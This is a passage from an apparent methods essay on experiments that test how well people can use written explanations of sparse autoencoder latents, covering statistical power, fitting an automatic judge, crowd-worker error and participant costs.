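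More participants can't make up for too few units. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that with a fixed number of stimuli, power generally approaches a limit below 100% as participants are added. They cite research on lie detection, where studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 10 points on average, but the gain varies between units with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 10 units, the average gain has a standard error of at least 6.3 points, and even an unlimited number of participants would give only about a 30% chance of detecting it. With 64 units, the standard error can fall to 2.5 points.

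For the same reason, showing participants different items is better than showing everyone the same ones. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people who each give 15 responses can cover either 15 stimuli or 450, and the second design always has more power. Text experiments can easily vary the passages across participants, because passages are easy to produce, and can vary the units to some extent.

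A replication of the experiment should use new latents. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a direct replication needs new stimuli as well as new participants. A second laboratory that reused the same 64 latents could confirm that the result holds for other people, but not for other latents.

### Fitting an automatic judge

The human answers can be used to fit an automatic judge, as the vision researchers did for images. The judge reads the same explanation and passages as a participant and predicts an activation for each marked word, s₁ and s₂. The probability that a person chooses the first passage could then be

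P = λ/2 + (1 − λ)·σ((s₁ − s₂)/α)

where σ is the S-shaped function used in the Machine Interpretability Score, α sets how noisy the choices are, and λ is the share of trials on which people guess. The judge should read each pair in both orders, and the two predictions can be averaged to remove any preference for the first passage.

The experimenter chooses α and λ so that the formula best predicts what people chose, including their mistakes, rather than to make the judge as accurate as possible. If a judge scores 95% with explanations that leave people at 70%, its score reflects information that people can't use. The judge also has to reproduce the differences between conditions. A judge that does equally well with real and swapped explanations is not using the explanation, even if its average score matches the human average.

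The test set should consist of whole units that were not used for fitting, because a random split of the answers would put answers about the same unit in both sets and make the test too lenient. Two harder tests leave out all units from one language model, or all explanations from one explainer. The second matters because explanations may be easier for a judge to use when a closely related model wrote them. If so, the judge would favour that explainer in every later comparison. With only two models and two explainers, each of these two harder tests would give one or two results, so the human data should cover at least three or four of each.

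Ten answers per unit in each condition are also too few to test a judge closely. With the variation assumed above, the noise ceiling for single units would be about 0.73, and raising it to 0.9 would take around 38 answers per unit. An experiment could collect ten answers for most units and 40 for a smaller group set aside for testing the judge.

Planted functions could provide extra training data at little cost. Schwettmann and colleagues trained a version of Vicuna-13B to match descriptions to examples from their functions. It was more accurate than GPT-4, and its judgments correlated highly with those of people doing the same task. But their functions have clear rules, so a judge trained on them may do worse on latents that only roughly match a description. It would still need to be tested against human answers about real units.

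### Cost and participants

In trials with exemplars, participants spend most of their time reading them. At 25 words per passage and 240 words a minute, the two queries take about 12 seconds to read, and eight exemplars add 50. If the decision takes eight seconds, a trial lasts about 20 seconds without exemplars and 70 with them. Only two of the five conditions include exemplars, so the average is about 40 seconds. Forty trials, five more with planted units, and five minutes of instructions and practice take about 35 minutes in total.

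Colin and colleagues paid participants in their 2026 vision study about $16 an hour, and about 14% of the people they recruited failed the checks. With the same pay and failure rate, the experiment with 3,200 answers would need 93 people and cost under $900, and the one with 8,950 answers would cost about $2,400. These totals exclude recruitment website fees, pilots and the intervention arm. The easiest planted units can also serve as catch trials.

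Writing the near misses takes more work than the main task, because somebody has to check whether each passage fits the explanation. Crowd workers make mistakes at this. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured an error rate of about 13% on images with unambiguous labels. They combine several workers' answers using Bayes' rule, starting from how common the concept is. Suppose 1% of inputs fit an explanation. At that error rate, if two out of three workers say that an input fits, a majority vote accepts it, but the probability that it fits is only about 6%. If all three say so, the probability is 75%. Passages that a language model wrote to fit the explanation are much more likely to fit in the first place, so fewer workers are needed to check them.

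In the same study, Oikarinen and colleagues saved even more by choosing which inputs to show. Most inputs are irrelevant to a given neuron, so a random sample may contain none that fit its explanation. They used an inexpensive model to guess which inputs would be informative, showed those more often, and weighted each answer to correct for this selection. This reduced the number of labels by a factor of about 30. An automatic judge could select pairs of passages in the same way, for example by favouring those on which two explanations should lead to different answers.

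Whether to recruit lay people or experts depends on who will use the explanations. Experts in the vision experiments did little or no better than lay people, but written explanations can contain technical terms. Someone who doesn't know what a subordinating conjunction is can't apply an explanation that mentions one, even if it's true. Testing participants on planted units whose explanations use similar vocabulary would show whether the terms are the problem. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders may also know that many latents respond to single words, and so guess better without any explanation. The experiment should therefore compare how much the explanation improves each group's accuracy, rather than how accurate each group is.

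That comparison needs a large sample because each group's improvement is already a difference between two conditions. Detecting a 10-point gap between the improvements takes about twice as many answers, or 650 independent ones per condition in each group, and few laboratories could find enough experts. A practical compromise is to recruit lay participants for the main experiment and ask about ten experts to do a subset of the same trials, which would be enough to notice a very large difference. If only professional auditors will read the explanations, the main group should be people with an auditor's training, even if that means testing fewer units.
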